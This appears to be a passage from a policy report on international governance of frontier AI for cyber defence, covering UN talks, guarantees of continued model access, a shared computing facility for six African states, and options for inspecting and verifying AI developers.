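Affected states know things about misuse that developers may miss. The United Nations report gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile payments and local languages. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and Kenyan investigators are better placed to notice this than a company in San Francisco. But victims often know less about an attack than the developer does. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI, and a hospital with no security staff may notice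 nothing. Developers could also ask Kenya what it knows about misuse without giving it a say in the rules.

The United States and China would not need Kenya's help to make most frontier developers test their models, but they would need it to arrest a gang in Nairobi that had downloaded Kimi K3 or to install patches in Kenyan hospitals. The argument that Kenya's help is needed is therefore strong for policing, patching and the misuse of open weights, but weak for duties on developers. Kenya would also need trained staff to do its part, and attending meetings would not provide them.

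The claim about legitimacy is stronger as a moral argument than as a prediction. People whose hospitals bear the risk have a good case for being heard, whatever effect hearing them has on compliance. But governments do adopt rules they did not write, as the Brussels effect shows, and many parties to the Budapest Convention had no part in drafting it. Russia and China, however, stayed out of that convention and took part in negotiating another at the UN. Exclusion seems most damaging when the excluded states are powerful enough to build an alternative.

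The prediction about rival suppliers has some support. Chatham House sees many countries facing a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, and after the June export directive analysts expected some customers to leave American developers. But those customers were alarmed by losing a service without warning, and seats in Washington's AI groups had not protected Britain or Japan from this. This step in the argument therefore supports reliable access to models more than a place in negotiations. It also appeals mainly to Washington's interests, since a Kenyan hospital may be content with a Chinese model that works.

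The argument is strongest for tasks that affected states must do themselves, such as patching, warning one another and investigating crimes. It is a weaker reason for the United States and China to let every country help set the duties of American and Chinese AI developers.

### The case against: slow talks, leaks and weak rules

The Dialogue first met more than 21 months after the UN decided to create it. Even at AISI's older estimate of one doubling every eight months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown about sixfold in that time. Opponents of universal talks argue that such delays are unavoidable when every state must agree, and that the resulting text requires little of anyone.

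The talks on autonomous weapons that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 support them. These weapons can select and attack targets without human control, and states have discussed them for 14 years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting these negotiations.

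According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the participants agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow." The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a stronger text.

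The talks are strong evidence against letting every participant veto a decision, but much weaker evidence against inviting many participants, because the number of countries was not the main obstacle. Most of them supported work towards a treaty, and activists blamed Russia and the United States, which develop such weapons and want fewer restrictions on them. A smaller meeting that included those two would have had the same problem. A meeting without them could have agreed on rules quickly, but the rules would not have bound either country.

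States face the same choice with frontier AI. A small group without the United States and China covers few of the important developers, while arrangements that include both, such as their incident channel, have so far produced little detail. States could consult everyone and decide by majority, but outvoting the United States would not oblige it to regulate OpenAI.

Some UN members might exploit unpatched flaws if they learned of them, but the panel and the Dialogue don't handle information about such flaws, so their record isn't evidence of how well the UN would protect it. Small groups leak too, as the WannaCry exploit and the unauthorised access to Mythos showed. States can also discuss when a developer must warn a hospital, and how soon, without seeing the code that would break into it. The risk of leaks therefore justifies restricting access to technical details much more than it justifies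 restricting who helps write the rules.

### Whether UN policy deepens dependence

Critics who want the UN to do more also doubt its direction. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel condemns the concentration of AI in a few companies while encouraging countries to adopt AI faster. To adopt it faster, developing countries would need chips, cloud services and models, and the same few companies sell most of these. A country could build a data centre with a local firm and still run OpenAI's models on Nvidia's chips.

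He makes the same objection to the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed to help pay for computing power and training. If technology companies contribute their own models and computing services, the countries the fund helps may become more reliant on those companies.

The UN does not appear to have answered McNeil directly, but its report contains part of a reply. The panel warns that countries using foreign systems can gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. It notes that a supplier cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and suggests that coalitions of countries pool money, data and computing power. It also expects national security concerns to keep the most powerful models restricted. It argues that if other countries had better access to computing, states that can cut off the supply would have less coercive power.

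McNeil acknowledges some of this, but he complains that the panel identifies the problem without recommending reforms that would take control away from the companies. The panel could hardly have recommended them, because governments forbade it to prescribe policy, and McNeil accepts that the UN cannot impose such reforms. His objection is fairer when he applies it to the fund, because governments have yet to write the fund's rules.

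For cyber defence, more dependence may sometimes be worth accepting. Free credits for an American model could help a Kenyan hospital find its security flaws this year, whereas an independent African model might take a decade and still be too weak. But the hospital could end up building its defences around a service that Washington can switch off, as it did in June 2026. The fund could reduce that risk by paying not only for credits but also for local staff and computers that run open-weight models. The chips would still come from abroad, but a foreign government would find it harder to take them back than to close an account.

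## Proposals for shared defensive access and international verification

A government that uses a foreign model to protect its hospitals needs some assurance that the model will still be available in a crisis, and a way to check the developer's claims about it. Researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed arrangements for both, but few have worked out the practical details.

### Designs for sharing access

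| | Continuity guarantees | Access for cyber agencies | Middle-power coordination | Pooled computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The governments that sign | Developers, with agencies that governments nominate | Testing institutes and cyber agencies | A consortium of states |
| Who pays | Each government, mainly through concessions | Unsettled | Each member | Members and private partners |
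| Who may join | Partners the producer state accepts | Allied states | Middle powers | States that contribute |
| What members give up | Some freedom in foreign policy | Privacy of their requests | Some freedom to make separate deals | Money and sole control of the machines |
| What follows a breach | Compensation or the right to buy a substitute | Loss of the account | Loss of trust | Loss of computing time |

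#### Guarantees of continued access

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances from producer states, like those that countries already seek for energy and military supplies. The assurances would have four parts, which would work as follows in a shutdown like that of June 2026:

1. **Published criteria.** The US government would state in advance which capabilities or safeguard failures could lead it to restrict a model.
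2. **Advance consultation.** It would warn partner governments before acting, so that a health ministry had time to switch to another model.
3. **Exceptions for defenders.** Hospitals, utilities and cyber agencies on an agreed list would keep their access.
4. **Remedies.** A country that lost access anyway could claim compensation or buy a substitute on agreed terms.

The exception for defenders would have made the most difference in June, when officials took 14 days to exempt even selected American organisations. But it works only if the developer keeps an up-to-date list of protected accounts and can keep them open while it closes the rest.

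Dependent states would need something to offer in return. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of machines that print advanced chips, and to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of those chips. The Netherlands could therefore bargain with Washington. Kenya has no comparable asset, so it would probably need to join a coalition with a country that does.

The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security emergencies, and would have described the June directive as one. An agreement could limit that exception by requiring the government to give written reasons within a few days, and by letting any restriction on defenders lapse unless renewed. A Kenyan hospital still couldn't force the US government to restore its access, but US officials would be breaking a written promise if they gave no reasons.

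#### Access for cyber agencies abroad

Developers already give early access to defenders they choose. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more structured schemes that would let national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states keep their access even when other users lose it. Each government could nominate an agency in advance, and the developer would then be obliged to serve it.

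Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2025 paper by Murphy and Stone on "trailing-edge organizations", which are poorly funded, run old systems and face better-equipped attackers, but cannot adopt AI defences on their own. One trained national team in Nairobi could help many hospitals by scanning their software, ranking the flaws and helping to install the patches.

In return, the team would have to accept monitoring. The developer could restrict the team to scanning systems it had registered as its own, and close its account if it tried to scan a neighbouring country's ministries. Some agencies would find this hard to accept because they work closely with intelligence services. Britain's NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

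Limiting the arrangement to allied states is a more serious weakness. The arrangement would cover Australia and Japan, but could exclude many of the countries with the weakest defences. Producer states could avoid this by admitting any agency that accepts the monitoring, whether or not its government is an ally.

#### Coordination among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some international influence, but far less than the United States or China. According to Chatham House's June 2026 commentary, they can align with one of the two, offering its AI companies data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. This can bring benefits, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and improving cyber defence.

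It prefers that middle powers coordinate with one another, and suggests three steps:

- Strengthen the network of AI security institutes so that it can share information about threats during a crisis and support rapid response teams that work across borders.
- Negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The companies want to keep their customers' trust and avoid disruption to whole systems, which gives the bloc some influence.
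- Prepare emergency backchannels in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and the United Kingdom, in case direct talks between Washington and Beijing stall.

The institutes test models, but the people who restore a hospital's systems after an attack mostly work for cyber agencies or private security firms. So the network would have to bring in the agencies before it could respond to a crisis.

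Chatham House proposed bargaining with companies nine days before the US export directive. That approach now looks less promising, because a company that promises early access to a new model cannot keep the model running against its own government's orders. Of the three possible go-betweens, Britain, Singapore and Switzerland, Switzerland may now be the easiest for China to trust, since the other two signed the Pax Silica declaration in November, which Beijing criticised.

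#### Europe's new research laboratory

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) reports initial resources of more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computers.

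According to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe should invest where its dependence is most dangerous, because the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

EFAI will do little for cyber defence soon. The laboratory plans to study new learning methods, simulation and models that predict how physical scenes change, and its founders have announced no role in protecting networks. Its computing power is also modest by frontier standards. Its 100 million chip-hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year. That is roughly a ninth of the 100,000-chip cluster that Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the standard unit of frontier computing in 2026.

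EFAI's legal structure is a more useful model for other regions. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a public consortium will pool the participating states' computing capacity and own the laboratory, which will hire researchers and divide the computing time between projects. States can contribute time on machines they already have, so they don't need to build a new data centre together. Other states will be able to join.

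The founders have not yet said which sites will provide the hours, how they will divide the contributions or under what licences the laboratory will publish its models. The licences matter most to outsiders, because a Kenyan university could use EFAI's models without joining if the weights were published. If EFAI keeps the weights private, European taxpayers will have funded another closed laboratory. Libnanews reports that operations should start in the second quarter of 2027.

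### A shared facility for six small states

Suppose that Kenya and five smaller neighbours want a shared computing centre to run open-weight models for their hospitals, utilities and ministries. The example below picks figures within Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost ranges for a single country and makes these assumptions:

- The computers and building cost $50–150 million and last five years.
- Staff who test and operate the models cost $20–40 million a year.
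- Each state gets one model adapted to its languages and needs, at $2–8 million.

| Cost over five years | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and building | $50 million | $150 million |
| Staff | $100 million | $200 million |
| Six adapted models | $12 million | $48 million |
| Total | $162 million | $398 million |
| Each state's equal share, per year | $5.4 million | $13.3 million |

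A state that built the same centre alone, with one adapted model, would pay about $30–72 million a year. Sharing therefore saves each member more than four-fifths of the cost, provided that one centre can do the work of six.

It probably can on an ordinary day. Ten copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, would need 640 chips and cost $19–32 million, which fits even the low budget. Staff are the largest expense in both estimates. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, the lower staff budget pays for 200 people, or about 33 per member state.

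A shutdown of American models would be harder to handle, because all six states would need the centre at once. The members could reserve one copy of Kimi K3 for each state and keep the other four for whichever country is under attack. They should agree on this in advance, since their health ministers are unlikely to divide the copies fairly during an emergency.

Equal shares would be unfair to the smallest members. If Kenya produces half of the group's combined income and pays half the bill, it would pay $16.2 million a year under the low estimate, and the other five would pay an average of $3.2 million each. Kenya would still pay little more than half of what its own centre would cost, but it might demand extra votes or computing time in return.

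The country that hosts the machines could cut off the others, much as the US government did in June. To reduce this risk, every member could keep its own copy of the model weights, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk, and the group could put some of the chips in another country. A member that stops paying should lose its routine computing time. The agreement could still let that member's hospitals use the centre in emergencies and add the cost to the member's debt, because cutting them off during an attack would defeat the centre's purpose.

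The group would still need foreign chips, possibly under an American export licence, and its models would be months behind the best. But it would gain trained staff and a service that no foreign government could switch off remotely.

### Amodei's proposals for verification

Access helps a country to defend itself, but does not show whether a developer in another country is acting responsibly. At the Security Council meeting of September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation, as Xinhua reports:

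- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that states can assess frontier models and check whether others are keeping their commitments
- global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with a system for notifying incidents.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. The two companies already test their own models extensively, so a common standard would cost them less than it would cost a smaller competitor. Common standards may still be a good idea, but this advantage gives governments a reason not to let the companies write the tests.

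States could agree relatively easily to ban the use of AI for biological weapons, since most have already banned the weapons themselves under a treaty that took effect in 1975. That treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret programme. A ban on this use of AI would have the same weakness unless states also adopted Amodei's proposal on verification.

A narrow agreement on hacking would be hard to reach, because many governments break into foreign networks and won't promise to stop using AI to do it. States might agree more readily that developers must test a model's hacking skills before release, or that nobody may use AI agents against hospitals. The testing rule would be easier to verify, because tests leave records with a known company, while attacks on hospitals are often hard to trace.

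### What inspectors could check

An inspector could start by counting chips. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American rule of January 2025, would then take:

- 29 days on 100,000 chips
- 290 days on 10,000 chips
- almost eight years on 1,000 chips.

If inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they have been running, they can work out the largest model the site could have trained. Large clusters are also hard to hide, because 100,000 chips can need 180 megawatts, which would show up in electricity records.

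This method becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a developer two years from now could match the result of the 29-day run with 12,500 chips instead of 100,000. Counting chips would also miss most people who only run a model. At the same rate per chip, the 64 chips for Kimi K3 would draw about 100 kilowatts, so a criminal could hide them in an ordinary commercial building.

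| | What inspectors could check | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Number of chips, electricity use, the largest possible training run | Whether a cluster is training a hacking model or a harmless one, without access to its software |
| Test results | Whether the developer's tests give the same result when repeated, and how the model does on new questions | That the model lacks a skill the testers failed to bring out |
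| Security of weights | Who can copy the weights, and whether a hired team can break in | That nobody has already taken a copy |

The last of these limits has no close equivalent in nuclear inspection. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, while stealing uranium reduces the stock.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes three levels of verification in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). Inspectors would first review a company's safety commitments and records, then test how its models behave. At the third level, they would use technical tools such as hardware attestation and privacy-preserving audits, which the report says states should explore.

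With hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. In principle, an inspector could use this record to confirm that the model a company sells is the one that passed testing. A privacy-preserving audit would let an inspector check a specific fact about a system, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, without seeing the underlying data. Both techniques exist in some form, but states would have to trust the chips and the audit software, which may come from a rival country.

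### Who would do the inspecting

#### Several institutes testing together

National AI security institutes could share the work of testing without creating a new organisation. Each government would pay its own staff. The institutes would give up some control over their methods, and they could exclude any institute that leaked results or reported them dishonestly.

A World Internet Conference report recommends that testers compare methods and run joint evaluations before they consider accepting one another's results. This order makes sense because the same model can seem safe in one test and dangerous in another. The report also recommends that testers separate what a model can do without safeguards from the risk that remains with safeguards on. A Kenyan ministry, for example, needs the first result to judge what someone who stole the model's weights could do, and the second to judge what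 an ordinary customer could do.

Suppose Britain's AISI tests a new model and Japan's institute repeats a tenth of the tasks. If their results agree, Kenya could reasonably rely on the British report. If the results differ, the institutes would have to explain why before anyone used them to decide which hospitals' systems to patch first.

The institutes could begin with open-weight models, and Chinese institutions may be willing to take part. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the report with a researcher from the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include Alibaba, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. But the report does not represent the position of any country or institution, so it is at most weak evidence of what the Chinese government might accept.

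#### An agency like the IAEA

Researchers discussed an international AI agency before models could carry out complete attacks. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists new international institutions among the field's proposals, along with licensing systems and pauses in development.

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, is an obvious example to follow. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors account for their nuclear material. Member states fund the agency according to an agreed scale. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

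The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the nuclear-armed states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered, while other parties must open all their nuclear material to inspection. An AI agency with the same structure would inspect a Kenyan data centre but not most American and Chinese developers, who build the models that need inspecting.

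Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and other parties undertake to help them. An AI agreement could usefully copy this by offering access to AI for cyber defence to countries that let inspectors check how they use it. This would give states that depend on others for AI a reason to join, but states that produce it would still need a separate reason to open their laboratories to inspectors.

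#### An agency like the aviation body

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot impose fines, but if a government's supervision falls short, other countries can refuse to accept that country's aircraft. Airlines therefore have a strong interest in good regulation at home.

An international body for AI would check, for example, whether the US government supervises OpenAI properly, but would leave American officials to test the models. If it found the supervision inadequate, other countries could bar OpenAI's products from their markets. The European Union could credibly threaten to do this on its own, while Kenya would need to act with other countries.

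A country can enforce aviation rules more easily than AI rules. An airliner needs permission to land in Kenya, but a hacker can attack a Kenyan hospital from abroad with a model that Kenya has banned.

#### A framework centred on the UN

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws on international governance in other sectors to propose a UN-centred system that would include all countries, assign clear responsibilities, and be both authoritative and efficient. UN bodies have struggled to combine authority with efficiency, because the states that would have to accept an agency's authority can usually delay its creation.

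The paper cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024 to support its case. These figures come from the OECD's monitor, which relies on public reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press attention. The paper also cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of them, about 3 per cent, targeted more than one EU country.

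That share is a weak argument for a global agency, but it understates the danger that countries have in common. Hospitals in two countries may have the same flaw even if nobody attacks both at once, and the figures predate AI models that can find such flaws on their own.

### How prepared governments are

These designs work only if governments have people who can carry them out. A 2026 World Internet Conference report assesses the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The report rates each country on 22 indicators across six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026 on 130 more detailed indicators.

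| Dimension | Ratings at the "relatively stable" level | Weakest area, with the number of countries at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
| International coordination and training | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
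| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limiting what deployed systems may do (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Supervising data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Sixteen of the 24 governments had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. Few had them for joint exercises, which is a particular problem for the middle powers because they would have to work together under pressure.

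High-income countries were better prepared overall. The other two income groups had similar results, but the poorest group included only three countries, so one unusual case could change its average. India's size and technical workforce also make it a poor guide to a small country's needs.

The study has other limits. The researchers chose countries partly because public information was available, so the sample probably looks better prepared than the world as a whole. It does not include Kenya. The study counts a published law as evidence even if nobody enforces it, and it may miss a capable but secretive cyber agency. The ratings also cover what companies and universities do, which favours countries with AI developers. The researchers warn against using the results as a ranking, and the study is more useful for finding common weaknesses than for deciding which governments deserve access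 to a model.

### Objections and replies

#### Producer states have little reason to agree

The United States would lose freedom of action under a continuity guarantee, and its developers already have foreign customers without one. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states without credible assurances build their own systems, as Europe did with Galileo. Few states could build their own frontier models, but customers can switch to Chinese open-weight models, and the lost revenue would matter to American companies. That commercial pressure may be enough to secure published criteria and advance notice, but probably not a right that foreign governments could enforce.

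Opening an account for a foreign cyber agency costs Washington less, and the agency could stop a criminal group before that group also attacks Americans. Middle powers can set up crisis contacts and test open-weight models without permission from either producer state. They can also pool computing power if they can get the chips.

This objection is strongest against a global inspectorate, because both Washington and Beijing would have to open their companies to foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1987 to inspections of each other's missile sites, under a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But those inspectors were counting large objects of known types, and each government wanted the other's missiles gone. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown a similar wish to limit frontier models.

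#### Wider access spreads dangerous capabilities

A continuity guarantee adds little danger because it only protects people who already have access. A facility that runs Kimi K3 also adds little danger, because criminals can download the same weights. A member government could still use the facility to help attack its neighbours, so the consortium should keep records of use that all members can inspect.

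In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading developers of closed models did not sign the statement as first published. Commercial interests may explain both positions, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while developers of closed models sell access to them.

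The defenders' argument is sound for giving an agency a monitored account to check its own country's systems. It is much weaker for handing over the weights of a model like Mythos 5, because a single theft would give attackers a permanent copy.

#### Verification exposes secrets

Inspectors who examine how a company protects its model weights learn where the protection is weak. If they come from a rival state, the inspection could help that state steal the model. The IAEA lets a country reject individual inspectors, but a similar right would do little to reassure a company whose most valuable asset can be copied onto a disk.

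The World Internet Conference suggests privacy-preserving audits and agreed boundaries between confidential and public information. The audits might eventually solve part of the problem. Until then, behavioural tests are safer because testers can send the model questions without receiving its weights. A government could use its own inspectors for security inspections and let foreign experts review the method, though those experts would have to trust the inspectors' findings.

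The access designs also raise secrecy problems. A regional facility keeps information about a hospital's security weaknesses from foreign developers, but the hospital then has to trust five neighbouring governments with it.

#### Models change faster than treaties

If an agreement guaranteed access to Mythos 5 by name, the guarantee would soon cover an outdated model. Negotiators could avoid this by promising foreign defenders the best model the developer offers to comparable American defenders. Testing standards also need to be easy to update. The International Civil Aviation Organization can revise the detailed annexes to its treaty without negotiating a new treaty, and an AI agreement could similarly let institutes update their tests.

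The regional facility can replace Kimi K3 with a newer open-weight model in days, but it cannot replace its chips that quickly. A model that needs 640 chips to run a single copy would use all of the facility's capacity, and the members might face a large bill before the five years are over.

Changing an inspectorate's powers takes longer, because states would probably want to approve every new limit on computing or right of entry. The slow ratification of the cybercrime convention suggests that a treaty on inspections could take effect several model generations too late.

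### Designs that could start now

Joint testing of open-weight models is the easiest proposal to start because the institutes already exist, the models are public, and a bad result would not reduce anyone's access. Crisis contacts among middle powers are almost as easy to set up, provided that the institutes involve the cyber agencies and practise with them.

A pooled facility is feasible for governments that can each spend several million dollars a year and keep the staff they train. Cyber agencies could get monitored accounts quickly if developers and the US government agree, and a pilot with a few countries outside the usual alliances would show whether the monitoring works. Continuity guarantees are worth negotiating because they would provide notice before access ends and an exception for defenders, but governments that receive them should still keep their own copy of an open-weight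 model.

A global inspectorate with access to developers' laboratories has no realistic chance of being created while the US and Chinese governments both oppose limits on their own companies. States that eventually want one could begin with a voluntary register of large computing clusters. The register would have gaps, but it would give future inspectors a starting point without requiring companies to reveal their model weights.
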